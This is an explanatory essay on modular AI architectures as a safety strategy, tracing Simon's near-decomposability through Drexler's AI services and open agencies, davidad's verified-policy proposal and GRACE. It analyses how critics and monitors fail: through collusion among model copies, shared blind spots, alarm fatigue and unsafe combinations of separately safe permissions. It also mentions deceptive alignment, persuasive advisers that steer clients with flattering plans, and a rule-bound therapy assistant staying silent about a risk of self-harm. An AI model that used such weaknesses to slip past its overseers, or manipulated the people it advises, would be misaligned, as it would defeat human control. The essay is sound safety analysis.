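# Modular AI design as a safety strategy, and its roots in Herbert Simon's near-decomposability

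## Simon's nearly decomposable systems and what the analogy claims

As an AI safety strategy, modular design means building a capable AI system out of many loosely connected parts instead of training one large system to do everything. Its advocates hold that people can bound, test and inspect each part separately, and that a fault in one part will do less damage than a fault in a single powerful agent. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a related idea in systems theory in 1962, which he called "nearly decomposable" systems.

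A *component* is a part of an AI system with its own task, inputs and outputs, which engineers can test or replace separately. An *interface* is the channel through which one component passes information to another, such as text, a plan or data in a fixed format. If one program writes a software patch and another tests it, each program is a component and the patch passes through the interface between them. *End-to-end training*, by contrast, adjusts a whole system at once to improve the final result, without prescribing what the inner parts do. A *unitary agent* is a single system that plans and acts towards its own goals and keeps its plans internal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) contrasted distributed AI systems with "opaque, unitary agents", and much of the later debate is about that contrast.

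### Two watchmakers and a safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems, from cells to business firms, consist of parts that themselves consist of parts. He gave one answer in a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to take a call, it falls apart. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he takes a call, he loses only the small assembly he is working on.

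If the chance of an interruption while either watchmaker adds a part is 0.01, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts, because 0.99 to the power 1,000 is about 0.000044. Hora finishes roughly nine assemblies in ten, but needs 111 of them for each watch: a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Simon combined these figures with an estimate of the work lost at each interruption and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

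An exact calculation is short enough to give. Let E(n) be the expected number of steps needed to put n parts together without a break. A watchmaker must first reach n − 1 parts and then take one more step, which with probability p sends the work back to the beginning. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n), and the solution is

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this comes to about 2.32 million steps. For Hora, it comes to 10.57 steps per assembly, or 1,174 for all 111. The ratio is close to 2,000, half of Simon's figure. Simon counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, which is about the average number lost when a call interrupts one, but nine attempts in ten finish and use all ten parts.

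The factor of two does not weaken the argument, and Simon warned against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biology. It matters more that Hora's advantage depends on p. At p = 0.001, the same formula gives Hora a modest advantage, with about 1,116 steps against 1,720 for Tempus. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, at 1,110 steps against 1,000, because joining the subassemblies takes extra work. That extra work is small compared with the work it saves when interruptions are common.

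Simon's other illustration, about search, is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly should expect to need about fifty billion billion trials, half of the 100^10 possible combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, at an average of fifty trials each, and open the safe in about 500 trials.

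The clicks explain the saving, since both safes are divided into ten dials. A tester can check a part separately only if that part gives its own signal regardless of the state of the other parts. An AI system with ten components is like the safe that does not click if its final answer is the only result a tester can observe.

### Rooms, cubicles and thin walls

A system has what Simon called *near-decomposability* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly, but not negligibly, between subsystems. The standard example, from Simon's earlier work with the economist Albert Ando, is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat flow in the building can be described by a matrix whose entry r(i,j) is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree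 of temperature difference between them. This rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Simon called the matrix nearly decomposable because every entry outside these blocks is zero or smaller than some small bound, ε.

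In any system that such a matrix describes, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door, but hardly at all on how heat is spread among the cubicles there.

For example, a building might have two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each cubicle touches the other cubicle in its room and one cubicle in the other room. The coupling is 1 per hour within a room and 0.01 per hour between rooms.

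| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The temperature of A1 changes at the rate (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1), and the other three follow the same pattern. Adding the equations for A1 and A2 cancels the exchange inside the room, leaving only the exchange between the rooms. The gap between the two room averages shrinks at a rate of 0.02 per hour, so its time constant (the time a difference takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value) is 50 hours. Differences inside a room shrink at about 2 per hour, with a time constant of half an hour.

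If the cubicles of room A start at 40 and 20 degrees and both cubicles of room B start at 10, then after two hours the gap inside room A has fallen from 20 degrees to less than half a degree, while the gap between the room averages is still above 19. Someone who took readings only during those two hours might well conclude that the rooms don't affect each other. Ten days later, however, all four cubicles are close to 20 degrees, and room B has warmed by about ten. Weak coupling delays the influence of one part on another but does not remove it. A wall that insulated ten times better would stretch the 50 hours to 500 without changing the final temperature.

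### When a sparse link decides the outcome

Heat flow is an easy case because a small flow has a small immediate effect. *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* (Watson and Pollack, 2005) showed that a system can have a clearly modular structure and still depend heavily on the few links between its modules.

Watson and Pollack's model has four genes in two pairs. Each gene is either high or low. At every step, the probability that a gene becomes high is the share of its incoming connections that come from genes that are currently high. There are more connections within a pair than between pairs. They worked out which state of the first pair is most stable, meaning least likely to change at the next step. It is low-low when both genes of the other pair are low and high-high when both are high. The mixed states, high-low and low-high, are never the most stable. Studying the first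 pair alone could therefore narrow the four candidates to two, but not to one.

They call this condition modular interdependency, and describe a module as "separable" only if its best state does not depend on what the rest of the system does. The dials of Simon's defective safe are separable by this definition, so the safe is a poor model of a *nearly* decomposable system. Watson and Pollack fix this by letting each dial click at several settings, only one of which opens the door. With two clicks per dial, the burglar must still search 1,024 combinations of clicking settings, and with ten clicks per dial, ten billion. Listening to each dial alone no longer opens the safe, but it is still enormously useful compared with blind search.

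The philosopher Paul Cilliers had a broader doubt about near-decomposability. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, he called the assumption "a little optimistic", arguing that the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in any general way. He still thought the paper indispensable, but preferred to describe complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

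### What a safety argument has to add

Simon was explaining how complex systems evolve, how scientists can analyse them and why short descriptions of them are possible. He was not writing about AI safety, so an advocate who turns his account into a safety argument has to add three claims that the matrix does not guarantee: that failures stay local, that people can read the interfaces, and that testers can learn what they need from each part alone.

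*Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011) attributes to Simon the suggestion that modularity can contain the effects of harmful perturbations. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about brains, where sparse connections let modules work without constant coordination and so limit the impact of local failures. For AI systems, Simon's heated building illustrates this better than his watchmakers do. An interruption costs Hora only one small assembly, but that assembly simply falls apart, whereas the failure that matters most in an AI system is a faulty module that keeps running and passes bad output to its neighbours. In the building, a disturbance in room A does reach room B, but the thick wall gives the occupants of B time to do something about it. Failures therefore stay local only for a period of time,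 which helps only if someone notices the fault and acts within that period.

In Simon's building, the interfaces are easy to read. Once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in a room, a single thermometer per room describes everything that matters to the other rooms. Text between language models is very different, because a one-sentence message can carry a precise instruction that changes everything the receiver does next. Simon noted the general problem in passing when he remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires permit very specific strong interactions at great distances. A narrow interface can therefore have strong effects, and someone who can read a message may still not know what effect it will have.

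The safe shows that testing parts alone requires a signal for each part, and the four genes show that even with a good signal, the decisive question may depend on the neighbouring parts. The systems engineers Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) go further in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that conventional engineering relies on components keeping their properties after assembly, and that this approach "does not transfer well to intelligent systems", because intelligence belongs to the interaction between a system and its surroundings. This is a theoretical position about intelligence in general, and it still allows for bounded components that do one routine job reliably. The worry about assembly does have formal support, though. Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that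 agents which are safe on their own can behave unsafely together.

Simon would probably not have been surprised that the transfer takes so much extra work. He opens the 1962 paper by warning that analogies can mislead, and that everything depends on whether the shared features are "significant or superficial". He says the paper's own theories may be relevant to other fields, but that "application would be too strong a term". In *The Architect of Complexity*, the ecologist Levin thinks the warning is just as apt today, when scientists who move between disciplines sometimes settle for superficial similarities.

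Simon pointed out that nearly decomposable matrices describe "vanishingly few" of all conceivable dynamic systems, and fewer still when ε must be smaller. Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because systems with stable intermediate forms are the ones that have had time to evolve, but conceded that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems of any other kind. Even the economy, one of Simon's own examples, needed an exception because consumption has strong links to most other sectors. A shared memory that every component of an AI system reads and writes would be the same type of exception.

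The evolutionary reason does not apply to a network that engineers train end to end, because training does not assemble the network from stable parts that survive interruptions. Modular structure can still arise in networks without a designer. Salatiello reviews simulations in which it did, some when the environment changed in a modular way and others when connections were penalized. A developer who wants weak coupling between parts has to apply similar pressures or build the separation in by hand.

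It is unclear who first applied Simon's account to AI safety, and the obvious candidates did not. Salatiello cites Simon but discusses efficient learning and robustness rather than safety. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Atomic Units of X*, retell the watchmaker parable to support a theory of reusable units of knowledge. *Modularity and assembly*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, does make the safety case, recommending modules that developers can test separately and replace when they fail. However, it takes its theory from *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow's 1984 book on disasters in complex, tightly coupled technologies, and does not mention Simon. Drexler's 2019 report, which starts from how engineers produce AI systems and the tasks those systems perform, does not include Simon in its reference list either.

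## How Drexler's AI services and open agencies are meant to work

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* to challenge the idea that dangerous AI would arrive as a unitary agent with superhuman skill at everything. In that scenario, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier until such an agent emerges. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the scenario in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

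Drexler accepted that AI would speed up AI research, perhaps explosively, but denied that this requires an agent. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, like the subsystems in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, and none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can automate human tasks one after another, it can automate these too. The research process as a whole then improves itself without any single system improving itself. Drexler also argued that a system on its way to superintelligence would be an excellent AI developer before it was any good at seizing power, and that its owners could first use that skill in an ordinary, open development process.

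Drexler replaced the agent with *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). An *AI service* performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time. No single service has to be general, because the collection includes the service of developing new services and can build one for a task that no existing system performs. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, names "a deep rejection of anthropomorphism" as a cornerstone of Drexler's outlook. This rejection helps explain why he asks what an AI system does for its users and rarely asks what it wants.

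### A forecast and a recommendation

In his workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) labelled the idea "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that companies already develop AI as separate products for separate tasks, and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent capability. The prescriptive claim is that developers should keep to the pattern deliberately because it is safer. Drexler thought it fortunate that the safer approach matches what companies already do, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down.

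The recommendation may be sound even if the forecast is wrong. But if one general model turns out to be cheaper or better than a collection of specialised ones, developers who follow the recommendation will be at a disadvantage to competitors who ignore it. Evidence against the forecast therefore removes the main reason to expect anyone to follow the recommendation.

### Translation and its safeguards

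Drexler's simplest example of a service is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and then the job is over. Knowing more about history, chemistry, sport and human motives makes it a better translator, so developers have good reason to give it very broad knowledge, but no reason to give it a goal about the state of the world. They don't need a formal definition of translation either, because the training data and the scoring method convey the task. Drexler concluded that broad knowledge, even at a superhuman level, need not lead to strategic behaviour.

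The most basic safeguard is that the task is bounded. Money, influence or protection from shutdown would not improve the score on the present text, so training does not reward pursuing them. Drexler argued that strong optimisation improves safety, contrary to the usual fear. No bus will ever hold the land speed record, because the features that make it a good bus also make it slow. Similarly, if training penalises computation and side effects, it will remove abilities that the task doesn't need.

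This depends on developers building those penalties into the training, and on unneeded abilities making a system less efficient. The second condition now looks weaker. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, yet the language models that many people now use for translation can also plan journeys and write code. Their developers trained them for breadth, so they learned these abilities along with translation.

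Drexler also wanted to separate development from use. People would use a fixed version of a system while a separate process collected experience from many copies, trained a new version and tested it before release. The deployed system could therefore not rewrite itself, and testers would examine the same version that customers use. Each user would also encounter fewer errors. If 100,000 self-driving cars share a process that corrects every new error immediately after its first occurrence, each car has about a one in 100,000 chance of experiencing any given error. This assumes that someone notices the first occurrence and that the damage is tolerable. Those assumptions are more likely to hold for a misread road sign than for a system that behaves well until it is in a position to do serious harm.

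Developers can also restrict the information, memory and computing time that each component gets. Restricting information works however cleverly components encode their messages, because a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have. In Drexler's example, a system that has learned physics without any language could not work out the contents of a Wikipedia article. The safeguard depends on developers knowing what a component's inputs contain, including its training data, and what the component could infer from them. Developers can withhold little from a translator with encyclopaedic training, and Drexler acknowledged that some tasks need knowledge of indefinite scope.

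Drexler did not expect people to understand the inside of neural networks, and he did not think safety depended on it. If an opaque component has to call other services to do its work, people can monitor those calls. A food-production system would normally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm. This works only if the component lacks the dangerous skill itself. Drexler thought training could help, because a component that can already call a good external tool will not develop its own version if the duplication is penalised enough.

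Finally, people choose among the options that AI systems propose. A clever adviser can steer that choice, but Drexler replies that its incentive to do so depends on what its training rewards. Let P be the probability that the client follows a piece of advice, and V the value of the result if they do. If a refusal is worth nothing, an adviser optimised for results will maximise P × V, whereas one optimised for results *given acceptance* will maximise V alone.

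Suppose a plan with an honest description is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while a poorer plan with a flattering description is worth 7 and has a 90 per cent chance. An adviser whose score depends on acceptance will offer the flattering plan, because its expected score is 6.3 (90 per cent of 7) rather than 5. If persuasion adds nothing to the adviser's score, it will offer the honest plan. This difference disappears if a company selects its advisers by how much customers like the advice, and Drexler warned that competition could push companies to do this.

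Competition could also push people to let AI systems make decisions for them. Drexler granted this for missile defence and high-speed trading, where humans are too slow to compete. He thought strategy was different, because a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options just as well, and there is usually time to consider them. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for a very fast response but took decades of planning and revision.

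### From a request to a tested design

Engineering design is a harder case than translation. A useful design system has to model the world, make plans and talk to people, which is close to the standard description of a dangerous agent. Drexler's answer was to divide the work. If a hospital asks for a quiet water pump, his architecture would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A conversational interface takes the request, along with any sketches or references to earlier designs, and turns it into an informal description of the pump.
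2. Another component turns the description into technical specifications, such as a flow rate, a noise limit and a maximum cost, and refines them with the client.
3. The core of the system generates candidate pumps, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. It also applies constraints that nobody stated, for instance that the pump must not contaminate the water. A model that predicts human approval and disapproval helps to supply these.
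4. The system files useful new designs in a shared library for later projects.
5. Designs that pass a further screening and compare well with their competitors go forward for possible construction, and experience with the finished pumps informs later designs.

A separate development process builds and upgrades all these components. Drexler pointed out that a single agent with engineering skills would have to do the same work, but hidden from view. In the divided system, no component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

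People can also inspect the work between steps. The hospital can read the specifications, and an outside engineer can repeat the simulation. Neither check helps much if the specifications are wrong, because a pump can pass every test of a mistaken requirement. The unstated constraints are probably the weakest point. As Drexler noted, a model of human approval can evaluate the consequences someone has predicted but may miss those nobody foresaw.

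### What Drexler conceded

Drexler wrote in the 2019 report that the opportunities for control CAIS offers "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence. Services that can build any AI system can build a self-improving agent, and Drexler thought that someone probably would build one unless others actively prevented it. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Interacting services might also begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

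The same services would help people who want to do harm. They would also be very good at making products that people enjoy but that harm them, a problem Drexler suspected might be intractable. But he expected a world with superhuman services for security and monitoring to be better able to handle a dangerous agent than one without them. That advantage depends on the services arriving first and on defenders using them.

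### Plans, critics and a factory

Large language models did not fit the 2019 scheme neatly, since one model could do many tasks. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler noted that such a model produces varied outputs on request, most of which its users discard. He proposed organising large projects around this ability and called the arrangement an *open agency*. Separate components propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results, and humans choose among the plans.

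| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Internal to the agent | People supply them as prompts |
| **Plans** | Internal and perhaps unreadable | Several models write plans, and critics compare them |
| **Actions** | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Separate agents carry out limited tasks |
| **Control** | People face a powerful, possibly deceptive agent | Monitors report results, which lead to revised plans |

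Drexler said this arrangement suits jobs such as building a factory. Suppose a company wants to make batteries and has a budget, a deadline and a limit on water use. It gives these requirements to several generative models, which write twenty plans with different sites, suppliers and schedules. Other models check the plans for missing costs, flood risks and permits that the company is unlikely to get. The managers read the best few plans and the objections to them, then choose one.

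Agents with narrow assignments then start work. One commissions a soil survey and can spend only the survey budget. Another drafts the permit application but cannot submit it without a manager's signature. When the survey finds soft ground, a monitoring system reports the discrepancy, the planning models revise their plans, and the managers choose again.

If one planning model keeps favouring a bad supplier, its plan still has to compete with the others and pass review by the critics and the managers. If the plan is approved, the first order can still be small. The survey agent cannot buy the land, even if it calculates that buying would be advantageous. Changing the goal is also simple, because the goal is text in a prompt and no component has a lasting goal of its own to protect. All this takes time and computation, and Drexler agreed that a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for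 a narrow job such as driving or playing a board game.

### One model in every role

The parts of an open agency are roles, and Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The planner, the critics, the survey agent and the monitors could all be the same highly capable model with different prompts. This is a large change from 2019, when much of the safety came from limits on each component's abilities and information. A general model in the role of survey agent may be able to write malware. Monitoring its calls to other services also reveals less if it can do most of the work itself.

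The remaining safeguards limit what the model can do in its role, but not its underlying capabilities. The survey agent still has a small budget and no authority to sign contracts, the plans are still written down, and managers still choose among them.

In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler argued that roles are worth using even if a single model can do everything, because such a model makes them easy to create. A new role may need only a new prompt, and an extra check takes computing time rather than another employee. If little depends on any one proposal or action, people can use models that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

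Drexler acknowledged that language models, though in his view they have no built-in goals, have learned from many stories about power-seeking AIs and can easily play such a character. He therefore preferred to start every task from the same fixed model, with no memory of earlier tasks. Some work does need lasting memory, such as a factory project that runs for three years. Drexler suggested storing that memory in a form people can audit, but conceded that this might be hard to do without losing capability.

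Checks by copies of one model may also catch fewer errors than expected, even if the copies don't collude. If a planner includes a harmful step in one plan in a hundred, and an independent critic misses one such step in ten, one plan in a thousand gets through with a harmful step. If the critic overlooks the same harmful steps as the planner, the figure could be close to one in a hundred. Drexler asked for diverse and independent critics, and giving copies of one model different prompts may not be enough to provide them.

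### Two related designs

The AI safety company Conjecture wanted the components themselves to be understandable. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes AI systems that reason in human-like ways and have limits that developers can predict. They would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wanted developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was. Its test was that replacing the humans in any organisation with these systems should not greatly change how the organisation behaves.

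Conjecture admitted that this was a slower route to general AI and would not stop a malicious user. It also chose to publish few technical details, so outsiders had little to evaluate. Its later page, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, recommends building AI "by component" and training language models for specific, predictable tasks. According to Wikipedia, Conjecture's founder, Connor Leahy, led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from superintelligence. It is unclear whether Conjecture still works on cognitive emulation.

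In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas separated functions that people usually find together in one agent: having goals, understanding the situation, planning and being able to act. Different systems can supply these functions. In the factory example, the managers supply the goals, the generative models plan, and the agents with narrow assignments act. This division can erode if a planning model acquires lasting memory, a standing objective and access to the company's bank account, because it then has most of an agent's functions again.

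### Drexler's position in 2026

Drexler's more recent claims are stronger. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) synthesizes 27 articles written over two years. Drexler produced it by steering and editing summaries from the AI model Claude. It treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply to tasks, not as an entity with an agenda. It calls the open agency an "agency architecture", with competing planners, human decisions, bounded tasks and regular assessment.

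In 2019 Drexler wrote that the safeguards mitigate the control problem without solving it. He now argues that a system's structure can make its results trustworthy even if individual components are unreliable, because no component is critical. If he is right, developers don't have to choose between limiting a model's capability and relying on its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. They could use the most capable models for safety work too. Drexler still considers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to be aligned, a real risk, along with human misuse and systems that exploit flaws in their training objectives. He regards these as engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of high capability.

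Drexler also sees the spread of AI systems with several components as a sign that his forecast was right. But a system can have several components and still lack spending limits, independent critics and human decisions, so this trend supports the forecast better than it supports the safety claim.

Drexler bases the safety claim largely on a comparison with human institutions, which have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood the whole project. This is good evidence that divided work can be competent, but weaker evidence about safety, because the people in those institutions had separate interests, while one model could fill every role in an open agency. To address this, Drexler proposes giving the components opposing roles and different training, and restricting what they can communicate to one another.

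## Whether safe components make a safe system

Drexler now argues that a good structure can make a system trustworthy even if some of its components are not. Conversely, a system can do harm even when every component passes its tests. A test covers a component under particular conditions, and the other components can change those conditions.

Safety engineers knew long before there were AI agents that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson compares firing a reliable gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but only the first shot is safe. In an earlier book, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), she wrote that safety is "a system property, not a component property".

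### Two harmless capabilities

The smallest example for AI needs two agents and three capabilities. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, calls the capabilities u1, u2 and f, and f is forbidden. One agent has u1, the other has u2, and the only rule is that whoever has both also gets f. In a hospital, u1 might be access to patients' records, u2 the ability to email outsiders, and f the ability to leak the records. A tester who examines the agents one at a time will pass both, even though together they can leak the records.

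The general definition works in the same way. Start with a set of capabilities, apply every rule whose prerequisites are all in the set, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. If cl(A) stands for everything reachable from a set A, then

cl({u1}) = {u1}, cl({u2}) = {u2}, but cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}.

A set of capabilities is safe if no forbidden capability can be reached from it. Two agents with safe sets can still be unsafe together, but only if some rule requires at least two capabilities to unlock another. If one capability were always enough to unlock the next, one of the agents could have reached the forbidden capability alone, and the tester would have caught it. The proof is only a few lines long, and Spera acknowledges that computer security has dealt with combined privileges for decades.

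Spera analysed 900 tool-use trajectories (step-by-step records of tasks that call on several software tools) from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent contained at least one joint dependency (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). These were ordinary dependencies, like those in the paper's travel example, where booking a flight requires both a price and visa clearance. The figure therefore does not show that dangerous joint dependencies are common.

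An automated rule did much of the labelling, and a replication on two more benchmarks was still pending. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. These commercial ties don't cast doubt on the theorem, which anyone can check by hand, but they are a reason to want someone else to replicate the percentage.

The theorem implies that developers can't certify a system by checking only its parts, but they can still check the whole system efficiently if they know all the rules. They can pool the agents' capabilities and compute everything reachable in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. An unsafe combination is *minimal* if removing any single capability would make it safe. Spera states that deciding whether a given combination is a minimal unsafe one is coNP-complete, which in practice means intractable for large systems. This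 is almost certainly a mistake, because developers can settle the question by running the same fast procedure once on the full combination and once with each capability left out. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe combinations can be slow, because there may be exponentially many.

Knowing the rules is the harder condition to meet. Engineers can write down most of the rules for permissions such as database access, but nobody has a complete list of what a general language model can do with two permissions that look unrelated.

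The theorem also assumes that agents pool everything they have. In a real system, agents share only what the interface allows. The hospital can prevent the leak by giving the agent that reads records no route to the agent that sends email. A narrow route may not be enough to prevent it, since one line of text can hold a diagnosis. Weak coupling may only delay the effect, as in Simon's building.

In this model, capabilities can only unlock other capabilities, never block them, so removing one from a safe set always leaves a safe set. But in an open agency, removing a critic or monitor can make a safe system dangerous. The calculation is useful for finding bad combinations of permissions, but it cannot measure how much protection a critic provides.

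### Critics that fail together

Several critics protect a system only if at least one of them catches each bad plan. They might all let one through because they are colluding or because they share a weakness.

Drexler devoted a chapter of the 2019 report to collusion. He argued that collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, and when it can succeed despite a few defectors. It is also easier when the participants deal with one another repeatedly, see what everyone does, and know that all of this is true of the others. Designers can reverse each condition. They can use many different critics, any one of which can expose a bad plan. With two of Drexler's general safeguards, fixed versions without memory and restricted information, each critic makes a single decision without knowing what the others will do. Drexler concluded that, in a suitable architecture, adding more untrusted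 components can make the system safer.

When any single critic can raise the alarm, adding critics produces more false alarms. If each of three independent critics wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good plans, at least one of them will object to 27 per cent of good plans (1 − 0.9³). With ten critics the figure is 65 per cent. Managers who have to overrule most objections may stop reading them carefully, and a warning from one honest critic may then fail to stop a bad plan.

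Critics that share a weakness can miss the same bad plan without coordinating, so Drexler's measures against collusion help here only where they make the critics different. Suppose each of three critics misses 10 per cent of bad plans. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of bad plans get past all three (0.1³). But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss the 5 per cent of bad plans in that blind spot. Their independent misses let through only about another 0.01 per cent.

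| Share of each critic's misses that come from a common blind spot | Bad plans that all three critics miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

Even if only a tenth of the misses are shared, the failure rate is about eleven times what it would be if the critics' misses were independent. Adding more critics doesn't help much. With half the misses shared, a hundred critics would still let through 5 per cent of bad plans.

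Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The 60 per cent figure can't go straight into the table, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. But it is good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, and it suggests that buying critics from several companies only partly solves the problem.

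A team made of copies of one model is probably worse, since different prompts add only a little variety. Copies are also the participants most likely to collude, according to Drexler's own list. He considered the worry that superintelligent systems would infer that others like themselves exist and cooperate with them. He replied that they would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors, and would see that collusion was risky. That reply doesn't apply to a team of copies, because the judges and competitors would be copies too.

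Developers can measure how much the critics' blind spots overlap by planting known faults in plans and counting how often every critic misses the same one. The result will be reliable only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

### Proofs about the whole system

Another approach is to check what the combined system would do, whatever its parts are like. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed keeping three jobs apart: modelling the world and finding out what people want, planning, and acting. The central steps are these:

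1. People and AI services build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which people can understand.
2. With AI help, the people affected specify in the model's terms which outcomes are unacceptable.
3. An AI system searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that performs well in the model.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the policy keeps the probability of unacceptable outcomes low enough.

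To allow for uncertainty, the "model" is a range of models, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Nobody has to trust the planner. AI can speed up the verifier's search for a proof, but it cannot get a false proof accepted.

The plan works only if science is good enough to supply the model, people can specify safety within it, and verification becomes practical soon enough for developers to adopt it. davidad expected that if one of his hypotheses failed, it would fail detectably before deployment, so the project would be a flop and not a catastrophe. This seems optimistic about the model, because if it omits the rule that connects u1 and u2, the verifier will certify the hospital's agents as safe. A powerful planner is good at finding whatever the modellers left out, and a commenter on the proposal noted that a system able to find such a policy would also put "adversarial pressure on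 your theorem".

Proofs about components can combine to show that a system is safe, but only if they cover the right property. Suppose a purchasing agent is proven to keep every order below £10,000, and a payment service is proven safe for any order below £10,000. The two proofs fit together, because the first establishes the condition that the second relies on. But the agent can still bankrupt the company by placing a thousand orders, because neither proof covers total spending.

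The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up davidad's ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI. In 2024, ARIA planned to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, hoping to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that he had cancelled the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and she moved the emphasis to making society more resilient.

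According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, is due to finish at the end of 2027, and now focuses on open-source verification tools and cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million for work ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann is now the director and davidad a technical adviser.

The change counts against the political half of the plan more than the technical half. Verified software can be very robust. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But nobody has a specification for "this factory project harms no one" that is as exact as the microkernel's. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, safety depends more on specifications and assumptions, which people still have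 to examine.

### A separate module for moral reasoning

GRACE applies the same separation inside a single agent. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into three modules. A moral module uses explicit logical rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision module, which may be a language model, chooses a specific action. A guard blocks that action if it isn't one of the permissible kinds. An outside adviser, such as a person or an expert committee, corrects the rules after a bad decision.

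The main example is an AI therapy assistant that starts with rules to protect sensitive data and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classes the patient's location as sensitive data to be protected, so the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds a rule requiring it to report such risks, even at the expense of privacy.

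A patient was left in danger even though no module malfunctioned. The moral module applied its rules correctly, and the assistant followed them. The explicit rules make the cause easy to find and fix, which is an advantage over a single opaque network. But the correction comes after the failure, and in therapy even one failure may be unacceptable.

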